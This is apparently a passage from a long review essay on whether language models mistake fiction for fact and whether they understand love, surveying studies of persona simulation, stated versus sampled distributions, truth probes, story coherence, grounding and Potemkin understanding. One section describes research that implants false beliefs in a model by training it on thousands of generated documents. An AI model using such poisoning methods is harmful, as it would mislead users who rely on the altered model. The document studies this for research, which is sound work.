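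Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because web text rarely identifies its author's group. A phrase such as "a blind person" tends to appear in text about blind people, which sighted people may well have written. White people seldom mention being white, so much of the text that describes someone as white may also come from people who aren't. In one test, the researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This often brought the answers closer to those of group members, though differences remained.

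The models also gave a narrower range of answers than the groups' members did. A simulation can do this and still get a group's average right. If half of a group rates a policy 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the average but misses the disagreement. Narrowing the range differs from idealising the group, because it doesn't necessarily make the group look better or worse.

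Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety in the models' answers to next-word training, which they say rewards the more likely answer. That part of their argument is weak, because next-word training penalises a model least when it reproduces the full range of its corpus. All four models had also been trained further on instructions or conversations, which is a more likely cause. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied, but still less varied than people's.

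### Corpus, post-training or prompt

The agreeable agents and the mild losses have at least three possible causes, each of which would predict different results. People may present themselves as polite and contented in the training texts. Post-training may reward agreeable answers. Or the prompt may lead to the result, for example by assigning a harmless topic or showing one sum of money at a time.

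| Explanation | Prediction | Design that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Polite self-presentation in the corpus | The base model already shows the tilt | Test base models, or train the same model on different texts |
| Agreeable post-training | The tilt appears or grows after post-training | Compare a base model with its post-trained version, using the same prompts |
| Wording of the prompt | The tilt changes with the wording | Vary the wording for one model, and give people the same instructions |

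Bian and colleagues attribute the tone of their chatrooms mainly to post-training. In two public datasets, answers rated above the midpoint of the scale were more positive than those rated below it. But an AI model, rather than people, produced the ratings in one dataset, UltraFeedback. Helpful answers may also contain more positive words than refusals and apologies do, even if raters don't care about tone. All eight models in the chatrooms had some post-training, and the people in the comparison had different instructions, so the experiment can't separate the causes. The researchers call this evidence correlational.

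Marks and Vollberg's results are more informative because they include ratings from a base model, the largest version of Llama 3.1. It rated a £5 win at about +41 and a £5 loss at about −32, a difference that post-training can't have caused. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the model may have learned it from the mostly positive vocabulary of human text, though its corpus may also have included some chatbot answers from the web. The evidence is preliminary, since it comes from a single base model and an older version of the prompt. Wording also matters, since the lists of sums removed or reversed the difference in models that had it.

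Step-by-step prompts made GPT-4o predict much more rational behaviour from people without any change to the model, so the prompt accounted for much of the result in that case. Reasoning had the opposite kind of effect in the chatrooms, where the two models built for reasoning were less relentlessly positive than the others. Reasoning therefore doesn't consistently make a model's picture of people more or less idealised. It may favour whatever a model can work out explicitly, which would help the model argue in a debate but push it towards arithmetic when it predicts what gamblers will do.

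None of these experiments compared base and post-trained models under several prompt wordings while also giving people the same instructions. The chatroom experiment would suit this comparison because Meta has released the small Llama 3.1 model both with and without post-training. Researchers could give both versions the same debate questions, once with a request to stay in character and once with an explicit invitation to disagree, and have groups of people hold the same debates under the same rules.

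## Whether models keep depiction apart from fact

A model that writes debates in which people readily agree may still answer correctly when asked how often people disagree, so we can't tell from its stories alone whether it mistakes depictions of life for facts. A model might be able to do any one of three things without the others: label a text as fiction, state the true figure when asked, or reflect that figure in its output.

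### A test with a hundred couples

One model could be tested for all three. The test below is only a proposal, and all its numbers are invented except one census figure.

The researcher first asks the model, in 100 separate conversations, to briefly describe a married American couple and whoever lives with them, then counts the households with children under 18. In a new conversation, the researcher asks what percentage of married American couples live with their own children under 18. The Census Bureau's figure for 2025 is about 37%. Finally, the researcher shows the model its descriptions next to the census figure and asks why they differ.

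| Descriptions with children | Stated figure | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 38 of 100 | 40% | The model can state the figure, and its output agrees with it |
| 90 of 100 | 40% | The model can state the figure, but its output doesn't follow it |
| 90 of 100 | 85% | The model seems to take the usual depiction for a fact |
| 38 of 100 | 85% | The output is realistic for some reason other than the stated figure |

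Chance matters little here, since a model that gave 37% of couples children would nearly always produce between 28 and 46 such descriptions.

The second row is harder to interpret, because nobody asked the model for a representative sample. A novelist who knows the census figures may still put children in every house. The researcher should repeat the 100 requests, this time asking for a couple chosen at random from all married couples in the country. If the count drops from 90 to about 40, the model can use the census figure, but the original request didn't call for it.

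The model's explanation of the mismatch is weaker evidence than the two numbers. Its training data contains many sensible passages about how stories differ from statistics, so the model could write a similar one regardless of what caused the mismatch. The explanation does show whether the model can label its descriptions as fiction.

Even labelling is harder to test than it looks. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) describes a test that follows the same statement with "Is this true?" in one prompt and "Is this true in the real world?" in another. The test assumes that a model should give the same answer to both. That assumption holds for a statement about the boiling point of water, but if the statement is that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, someone could reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

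### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

The comparison between the descriptions and the stated figure follows *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024). The paper introduced the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference between how well a model can state a distribution and how well its samples follow it.

The researchers asked five models to reproduce how groups of people, such as Republicans or women, had answered multiple-choice questions. They took 100 questions from American opinion surveys and 100 from international ones, and collected new answers about how likely people were to read each of 235 books. A model could give a percentage for each option, or write 30 letters as if 30 members of the group had each answered. For some models, the researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to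 each answer letter coming next.

To score an answer, they compared the real share *p*ᵢ of each option with the model's share *q*ᵢ:

error = ½(|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + …)

An error of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means that the two distributions have nothing in common. They then averaged the errors and defined the gap as

gap = (error of the 30 letters / error of the stated percentages) − 1

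| Model | Stated percentages | 30 letters | Next-letter probabilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | | 44% |

Every model did better when it stated percentages. Opus had the lowest error by this method, but a higher error than GPT-3.5 when the models wrote letters.

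Some of the gap comes from chance. Stated percentages can be exactly right, but 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115. If this error is independent of a model's own error, and the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, 30 random draws from Opus's stated percentages would have an error of about 0.25, a gap of 12%. Opus's measured gap is much larger. The same calculation gives 8% for GPT-3.5, so nearly all of its 9% gap could be chance. These estimates are rough because a model doesn't have to write its letters at random and could count out the right number of each.

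The gap is also a ratio, so a model can have a small gap when both of its errors are large. GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap and the least accurate percentages. In the invented example where 90 of 100 couples have children and the stated figure is 40%, the error is 0.53 for the couples and 0.03 for the stated figure, which makes the gap about 1,670%. A model that stated 85% would have a gap of 10%, though its stated figure for American couples would be less accurate.

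The next-letter probabilities were much worse than either kind of written answer. GPT-4's were less accurate than a guess that every option is equally common, which has an error of 0.363. They put nearly all the probability on one or two options. Raising the temperature barely helped Llama, but it reduced GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, which means that much of GPT-4's error came from too little variety.

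Meister and colleagues found the same thing in a case where the model had nothing to look up. They told it how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked for a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were far from those in the prompt, although it could repeat the correct probabilities or write a sequence of 30 flips that roughly matched them.

For stories, this probably matters more than the official gap. People usually ask for one story at a time, and each new conversation starts from the same probabilities. The same request from a hundred users is therefore more like a hundred separate coin flips than one sequence in which each result can depend on the earlier ones. GPT-4's gap would be about 140% if it were calculated from next-letter probabilities instead of the 30 letters.

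Even the stated percentages aren't very accurate. When estimating how a group had answered the American survey and book questions, GPT-4 had an error of 0.204, modestly better than the 0.250 for people, who are known to misjudge each other's politics. When given only a group's name, the models also overestimated how keen Democrats are to read, giving a 25% chance that a Democrat would be "very likely" to read a book, compared with 12% in the survey. Giving the models examples of the group's real answers to similar questions greatly reduced this error.

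### When the likeliest answers differ

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to predict how people in different countries had answered the World Values Survey. They compared the percentages each model stated with the probabilities it assigned to each answer letter coming next. The most likely answer differed between the two on 37% of questions. A wider range of stated answers would not by itself cause this difference.

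For example, a model might estimate that 30% of a country would choose A and 28% B, with the rest split between C and D, but give B a 90% probability as its own answer. If the program running the model always picks the most likely option, the answer will be B every time. The estimated percentages may therefore describe the country well without predicting the model's own answers.

Liu and colleagues did not draw repeated samples. At a temperature of 1, the model would sometimes output its stated favourite, so their remark that it never does applies only when the program always takes the most likely word. The disagreement may also be slight in many cases, because the stated percentages were spread even more evenly than people's answers. If one answer has 30% and another has 28%, a small change reverses their order.

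Another of their results shows a limit to the "knowledge" in the percentages. They scored each method's most likely answer by how close it was, on the survey's scale, to the answer most people chose. The stated percentages scored 0.77 to 0.81 and the next-letter probabilities 0.75 to 0.81, and neither was consistently better. The stated percentages matched people's answers better overall mainly because their spread was more realistic. If the same is true of families, asking a model for statistics would mostly recover the variety missing from its stories, and would help less in correcting a wrong idea of the typical family.

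A model's spread of answers can be realistic partly by luck. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match to the percentages one model stated when it wasn't told to imitate a country, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian. Opinion in Mongolia happened to be divided almost evenly between the options, and the model tended to state even percentages. In the couples test, a model that stated 40% might likewise be giving a cautious middle answer. Meister and colleagues' models did better than even percentages would, so caution can't explain all of their accuracy.

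Liu and colleagues suggest averaging the two distributions, with a weight chosen so that the result usually keeps the model's most likely answer. Across six models, this raised agreement on the most likely answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also increased the distance from people's real answers from 28.8% to 33.8%. The average describes the model better but doesn't change the model's answers, which would take a different sampling method or further training.

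### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for a distinction between fact and fiction in a model's internal numbers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) leaves open the possibility that models represent whether a sentence is true, much as they seem to represent colours and directions, and use that representation to help decide what to write. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier used to predict from the internal numbers whether a sentence is true. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction, and Forecast in Large Language Models*, extend the question from fact and fiction to forecasts.

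*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested how 21 open models judged statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Besides true and false statements, it used statements from fiction, such as one placing the cartoon city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and statements with made-up names, such as one placing "Norminsk" in "Jamoates". It counted both kinds as neither true nor false.

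In one experiment, they put 100 of these statements in front of a true one and asked models whether that last statement was true, false or neither. The table shows how many of its previously accepted true statements a model no longer accepted, as a median across models.

| Statements in front of the question | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| From fiction | 27% | 34% |
| From fiction, and correct within the story | 17% | 29% |
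| Made-up names that resemble real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Made-up names that resemble fictional ones | 53% | 67% |

Familiar fiction disrupted the models less than made-up names did. Dies and colleagues suggest this is because the fictional places and words had probably appeared in the training data. They can't check that data, but the models gave higher probabilities to the fictional statements than to those with made-up names.

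Still, after reading a list of fictional places, a typical model stopped accepting about a quarter of the true statements about city locations that it had previously accepted. The experiment measured only the effect on true statements, so it doesn't show that the model began treating the fictional places as real. Reading 100 strange sentences may simply have led the model to predict that the next one would also be strange.

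The internal results were much steadier. The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then trained it again with the fictional or made-up statements labelled as true. The new probe stopped classifying as true fewer than 2% of the true statements about cities, 4% of those about drugs and 8% of those about word meanings. A model may therefore keep a fairly stable internal record of which statements are true even when its answers change. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though, because one changed what the model read and the other changed only the labels given to the probe.

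de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, found a similar difference between internal signals and answers when they tested whether models notice contradictions within a story. They used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them written by psychologists for studies of human readers. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger. One version has said that she never worries about her diet, and the other that she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years.

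The table shows how well different measures separated the coherent stories from the incoherent ones. A measure that guessed would score about 50%.

| Model | Probe at the key sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Model's own coherence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 71% |
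| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84% | 63% | 74% |

Llama 3.1 70B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the incoherent ones 4.6. The smaller Qwen2.5 gave both 6.6. Having the models reason before answering didn't reliably help, and sometimes led a model to flag harmless details as problems, such as a man exercising before his walk.

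The probe had an advantage over the models because the researchers trained it on labelled examples and gave it the location of the contradiction. It was much less accurate at the end of the story, where a model has to give its rating, and for two of the smaller models it was less accurate than the rating.

The probe may also have detected surprise rather than contradiction. de Langis and colleagues added a version in which a friend wrongly believes Mary is a vegetarian, so the cheeseburger is unexpected but consistent with the story. Probes separated this version from the incoherent one only 41% to 64% of the time. The internal signal is still more accurate than the model's stated judgement at the key sentence, but it's doubtful that it reflects an understanding of the story.

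The models were also better at noticing when an event didn't suit its setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert, than when a character acted against an established trait. Human readers spent about as long on the key sentence in both kinds of story. Models learn about deserts from their training data, but they can learn that a character is a vegetarian only from the story. They may therefore rely too much on what usually happens in the world when they read fiction, which is the opposite of mistaking fiction for fact.

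### Making a model believe an invented fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on false documents to see whether the models would come to believe them. They began with a detailed account of a world in which a false claim is true, for example that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook pages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained an assistant, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the next word in all of them.

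By "belief", they mean that a model treats a claim much as it treats the facts it learned in pretraining. They tested this in several ways:

- **Use.** They asked for work in which the claim matters but the prompt doesn't mention it, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Pressure.** They warned the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
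- **Internal signals.** They used probes to check whether the claim looked more like a true statement or a false one.

The model trained on documents passed most of these tests for most claims. A model given the claim only in its instructions also used it in its work, but often gave it up under pressure. Editing the model's internal numbers directly worked poorly throughout. Longer reasoning made little difference to the document-trained model, which changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

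Training instilled plausible claims more firmly than implausible ones. The 24 claims ranged from news events that the model had no information about to obvious errors, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The obvious errors were the least stable. The model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

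The internal evidence is mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. They did the same for claims the model had only been given in its instructions, so these probes may partly track what is true according to the text at hand. For a stricter test, the researchers trained probes on a smaller model specifically to detect implanted falsehoods. These probes detected most of them, but missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The probes partly picked up a signal associated with hypothetical scenarios, so the model may store some implanted claims partly as suppositions. The signal could also come from the documents' unusually frequent use of words of surprise.

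A language model judged most of the answers. The researchers left out answers that didn't clearly favour either version, so the belief rates are a poor measure of how often the tested models hedged.

### Labelled as false, or told to pretend

Slocum and colleagues added warnings to false training documents to test whether a clear label would protect a model from them, as the word "novel" on a cover protects a reader.

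| What the training text contained | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| A line saying that the document is synthetic and meant to mislead | Weaker belief in the obvious errors, little or no change for the rest |
| The same line and a list of what is false | The same |
| A document with an instruction to pretend that the claim is true | No belief in the obvious errors, and less belief in the rest on one test |
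| A chat with an instruction to pretend that the claim is true | No belief once the instruction was gone |

When the researchers asked the model directly whether the labelled documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. Yet training on them still led it to treat the plausible claims as true. A model that can identify a text as false may therefore still fail to keep its contents separate from fact.

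In chats, the instruction to pretend worked much better, but the same kind of instruction in a document gave only partial protection. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chat instruction let the model learn the false answers as part of a role, without changing its ordinary answers. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't show such a separation inside the model.

A novel falls somewhere between these cases. Its author and readers understand that it is a pretence, but a model is pretrained on it as a document, usually with no instruction to pretend. So it isn't clear from these results how well a model would keep a novel's picture of marriage separate from the model's own picture of real marriages.

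### Forty thousand documents and a library of novels

Slocum and colleagues trained models on a narrow set of documents, whereas pretraining uses a huge corpus that includes some fiction. Their 40,000 documents contained about 20 million word fragments and made up half the documents in that stage of training. In a corpus of 10 trillion fragments, the same documents would make up one part in 500,000. The model would also learn from everything else in the corpus on the same subject, such as all the ordinary recipes that give an oven temperature.

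The narrow training also made models bring up their new topic too readily. One model had learned false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. It brought up Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, and it gave the false trial results to a character when asked for help with a novel about a drug salesman. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this habit. Starting every false document with the same tag also reduced it, because the model learned to raise the subject mainly after seeing the tag, but this did little to weaken its belief in the claims.

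Genre may work like the tag. Romances and encyclopaedia articles continue differently, so a model predicts the next word better if it can tell them apart, and pretraining rewards it for doing so. This could keep the conventions of romance fiction out of answers about divorce law. But as the tag shows, a model can learn when to mention something without learning that it is false.

The amount of fiction in training data probably doesn't limit the effect. False beliefs typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Five million tokens is about 50 novels at roughly 100,000 tokens each, and even early language models were trained on thousands of novels. But novels don't agree with one another or state their claims directly. Slocum and colleagues found that belief increased most when they revised poor documents to be more consistent with the invented account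 and to state it more clearly. Replacing the fictional people and institutions with real, well-known ones made no difference.

Romance novels show particular couples who separate and get back together, and other novels show couples who stay apart. Romance novels don't state that most separated couples reunite, but that claim is much more plausible than a new law of gravity, and plausible claims were the ones that took hold despite a warning. A model could learn the pattern as something that happens in novels, in life, or in both. Slocum and colleagues' documents all stated their claims as facts, so their experiments don't show which of these a model would learn from stories.

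## Whether a learned picture of love amounts to understanding it

Even a model that never confused novels with real marriages might not understand love. "Understanding love" covers at least four abilities, and a person or model could have some without the others. Suppose a woman is in hospital, and her brother sleeps in the chair beside her bed for nine nights and complains about the chair every morning.

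| Ability | In the hospital example | Evidence about models |
|---|---|---|
| Using the word correctly | Saying that he loves his sister | The texts that models write |
| Grasping how love bears on other concepts | Expecting him to worry if she gets worse, and seeing that he can love her and still complain | Comparisons with people's ratings of words and features |
| Recognising love in new cases | Taking the nine nights as a sign of love, though nobody uses the word | Tests with unfamiliar examples |
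| Knowing what it is like | Knowing how it feels to sit there | No agreed test |

Today's assistants clearly use the word "love" correctly, even in their most predictable love stories. Whether they have the other abilities that understanding love involves is a separate question from whether their picture of it is accurate. A teenager who expects every quarrel to end in a kiss has the concept of love but is wrong about quarrels. Someone could know every country's divorce rate without understanding why people marry.

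### An octopus on the telegraph line

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument against understanding. It argues that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. The paper defines form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers can intend to communicate with them. Understanding an expression, on this account, is working out what the speaker intends by it. For example, "Open the window!" is about an actual window, which a text corpus doesn't contain.

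In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict one islander's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

Small talk goes well, because its purpose is mainly social. When the first islander describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as the second islander often did. Then a bear attacks, and the first islander asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with the object.

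If the islanders were a couple, the octopus could easily answer their declarations of love. It could reply to "I miss you" with "I miss you too", and Bender and Koller would say the reader supplied all the meaning. Affectionate messages from a chatbot are therefore weak evidence of understanding. Asking for advice about a particular quarrel would be a harder test, though quarrels probably resemble each other more than bear attacks do.

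The bear example has become less convincing. In 2019, Bender and Koller described a similar emergency to OpenAI's GPT-2, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give sensible advice about bears. One could reply that the web is full of such advice, so a good answer doesn't show that the system knows what a bear is. But Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and this reply makes it hard to say what such a test would be. Many current models have also learned from pictures and from people's feedback, so Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to them directly.

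### Meaning from relations, reference from history

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts, rather than from the things the word refers to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises the debate, gives the examples of justice, prime numbers and quarks, which people don't learn about by looking at them. The role of love would include its connections with trust, jealousy and grief, and the fact that people can be furious with someone they love. On this account, knowing a model's design and training data isn't enough to determine whether it has the concept, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

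According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), even theories that base meaning on inference need some contact with the world. A speaker must be able to see a cat and say "this is a cat", and words must lead to action. For love, this would mean seeing the brother in the chair and judging that he loves his sister, and staying the night out of love for her. A model trained on text has only descriptions of such sights and actions. This objection is perhaps weaker for love than for cats, because people do much of their loving in words, through promises, apologies and letters, though a model that learned only from letters would still miss touch and presence.

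On a conceptual-role account, a model could also learn a distorted concept from a distorted corpus. If most depictions of love in its training data come from romances, the model may learn how love relates to other things in romances. It would then have a concept of love, but a somewhat different one from that of most married people.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière ask the narrower question of how the numbers inside a model could refer to anything. They answer that an internal state can refer to something if it carries information about that thing and training shaped it to do so. Preference training could meet the second condition, because people reward answers partly for being true of the world. Mollo and Millière argue that this requires neither a camera nor a body, but they don't claim that a model whose states refer also understands.

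Their account works better for oven temperatures than for love. A rater can check an answer about baking but usually has no real couple to compare a love story with, and raters tend to prefer familiar text. Training may therefore keep an internal state because it helps the model write what raters find touching. Their account would then leave it unclear whether that state refers to love or to a kind of writing that people like.

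According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Mandelkern and Linzen suggest an easier way for a model's words to refer to things. People can talk about the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with them, because they belong to a community in which these names have a history. A model trained on that community's texts may inherit the reference. This seems plausible, but referring to something takes little understanding of it. Someone who has heard the word "quark" once can refer to quarks just by asking what a quark is. If a model inherits reference this way, its love stories are about love, but it could still understand love badly.

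About half of the language processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Ellie Pavlick argues that the question is empirical and that studying models' internal representations will do more to answer it than thought experiments.

### What the concept looks like in people

To compare a model's concept of love with people's, researchers first need to know how people's concept is organised. A prime number can be defined by conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Psychologists looked for a similar definition of love but couldn't agree on one. In her 1986 thesis, *Prototype analysis of the concepts of love and commitment*, Fehr tested whether love is instead a prototype concept, with features that are typical to different degrees and no sharp boundary. Several of her tests could be adapted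 for models.

| What people did | What Fehr found | A similar test for a model |
|---|---|---|
| One group listed features of love, and another rated how central each was | Features listed more often tended to get higher ratings | Collect lists and ratings in separate conversations, and compare their order with people's |
| Judged sentences with "sort of" in front of a feature | This sounded odd with central features and natural with peripheral ones | Compare the probabilities a model gives to the two kinds of sentence |
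| Read about a loving relationship and judged what would happen if a feature was violated | Violating a central feature reduced love more | Write new descriptions and ask how much each violation matters |

The last test is probably the most useful because it uses a new description, which the model can't have been trained on. A model may have been trained on the published lists of features and could repeat them.

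Regan, Kocan and Whitlock (1998), in *Ain't love grand! A prototype analysis of the concept of romantic love*, found that trust, honesty and sexual attraction were among the central features of the concept. The concept also covers unpleasant feelings. *The Structure of the Concepts Related to Love Spectrum* (2019) mentions anxiety, jealousy, guilt and hatred alongside joy and contentment. By this standard, a model that listed only the pleasant features would have an idealised concept, even if it ranked them correctly.

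Fehr and Russell (1991), in *The Concept of Love Viewed From a Prototype Perspective*, found that people could rank kinds of love, such as maternal love and infatuation, from better to poorer examples of love. In a brain-imaging study, *Six types of loves differentially recruit reward and social cognition brain areas* (2024), participants gave romantic and parental love the highest ratings and said that love for strangers corresponded least to their own idea of love. Fehr (1994), in *Prototype-Based Assessment of Laypeoples Views of Love*, notes that love for friends and family may be more salient to ordinary people than romantic love, the kind most researchers had studied. A model that answers every request for a love story with two strangers who become a couple therefore leaves out some of what people consider the best examples of love.

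In *Characteristics of romantic love*, Bergner, Davis and colleagues (2013) challenge the prototype account, using evidence from 390 participants to argue that romantic love may have essential characteristics. If they are right, a model could closely match people's average ratings and still be seriously wrong, because it might treat an essential feature as merely very typical. It would then accept as romantic love some relationships that people would reject outright.

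Both accounts describe what people believe about love, and some of those beliefs may come from films. A model that matched the beliefs perfectly would share people's concept of love, including its mistakes.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Fehr concluded that people can use the concept of love in an orderly way without being able to define it. Models, by contrast, can explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. In a simple example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then identified those lines as not rhyming.

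The researchers start from how exams test people. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions reveal the mistake. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if someone accepts *x* as a valid use of a concept and 0 if not, and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that matches *f*\* on all of *S* also matches it everywhere else. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if it answers everything in *S* correctly but still differs from *f*\* elsewhere, which means that a test that works for people doesn't work for the model.

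Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Of these definitions, 94.2% were correct. The models then had to decide whether given examples fitted a concept, write examples under certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks and misclassified about 27% of the examples. The reported rate for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing would score 1.

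The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and had psychologists judge whether each writer showed particular biases. In one of the posts about relationships, a 19-year-old worries because his girlfriend hides her phone and says little about herself. The psychologists judged whether he was assuming she had selfish motives ("naive cynicism") and whether he was overestimating how much others noticed him. They settled each label by a majority of three.

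The study's main weakness is that it has no measured error rate for people on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but people who can define naive cynicism may well disagree about the boyfriend. One definition may also be too easy a test, but when the researchers also required some correct classifications, the models did only modestly better on further questions.

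They also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept or no consistent idea at all. Each model produced an example or a non-example of the concept, then judged it in a separate conversation. The table halves the published scores for both tests to give plain percentages.

| Model | Misclassified other people's examples | Disagreed with its own examples |
|---|---|---|
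| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 2% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' failures reflect deep incoherence. This fits GPT-4o and Claude, but the other five models made about as many mistakes and seldom contradicted themselves. That pattern looks more like a stable misconception. Comparing mistakes with self-contradictions isn't quite fair, though, because a model's own examples may be textbook cases and easier to judge than other people's.

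A second, automatic test used questions from a general benchmark. Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then made up a related question, about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly called them third cousins, but rejected this answer when asked to grade it. Across nine models, such disagreements occurred in about 31% of cases. The researchers call their score a lower bound on misunderstanding, but some disagreements may not show misunderstanding. In half of the test, a model grades an answer that it was told to get slightly wrong. If it wrote a correct answer by mistake, an accurate grade would count as a failure.

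The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates don't describe current models. The framework would also have to change to apply to love. It assumes that every example either fits a concept or doesn't, which is true of haiku but, on the prototype account, not of love. For love, the standard would have to be how many people accept an example as love.

Oravecz, Muth and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *Do People Agree on What Makes One Feel Loved?*, asked people whether various everyday scenes were signs of being loved, estimated the consensus on each scene, and measured how closely each person agreed with it. They also measured response style separately from knowledge. This would matter when testing a model, because a model that labelled every scene as loving would get all the loving scenes right. A researcher could give a model new scenes, including some controlling behaviour that people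 might mistake for devotion, and compare its answers with the consensus.

### Ratings of touch, smell and heartbeat

Some of what people know about love comes through the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how well models capture this kind of knowledge. They compared ratings of about 4,442 words by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini with two large collections of human ratings. Seven scales measured qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body.

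People never agree perfectly about such things, so the researchers judged the models against the agreement between individual people. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
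| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues stress the decline from left to right. The models differ just as much, since only GPT-4 had any successes in the last two columns. The sense most relevant to love is probably interoception, the feeling of what happens inside one's own body, such as a racing heart. On that scale, GPT-4's agreement with people was only 0.11 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other. The gap for the other models was 1.8 to 4.1.

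Training on pictures may explain part of GPT-4's lead. Its improvement over GPT-3.5 was greatest on scales related to vision, and a scale's relevance to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. But GPT-4 is also newer and generally more capable. Gemini was trained on pictures too, and relevance to vision accounted for only 26% of the variation in its improvement over PaLM.

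The results concern what models output about human experience. A model could rate flowers high on smell because people write about their scent, so a perfect match with human ratings would show that it had learned how flowers relate to smelling, but not that it knew what they smell like. A poor match is easier to interpret, because it shows that the model lacks something most people could report, or at least doesn't produce it when asked. Xu and colleagues mention two possible reasons for a poor match. One is reporting bias, since people seldom describe which muscles they use, and the other is that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. More detailed text might reduce the gap in the first case but would help much less in the second.

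### A "loving" pattern inside Claude

Researchers have begun to look for emotion concepts inside models, as Pavlick recommends. At Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each of 171 emotion words, recorded its internal numbers while it processed them, and calculated

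pattern for an emotion = average over its stories − average over all emotions

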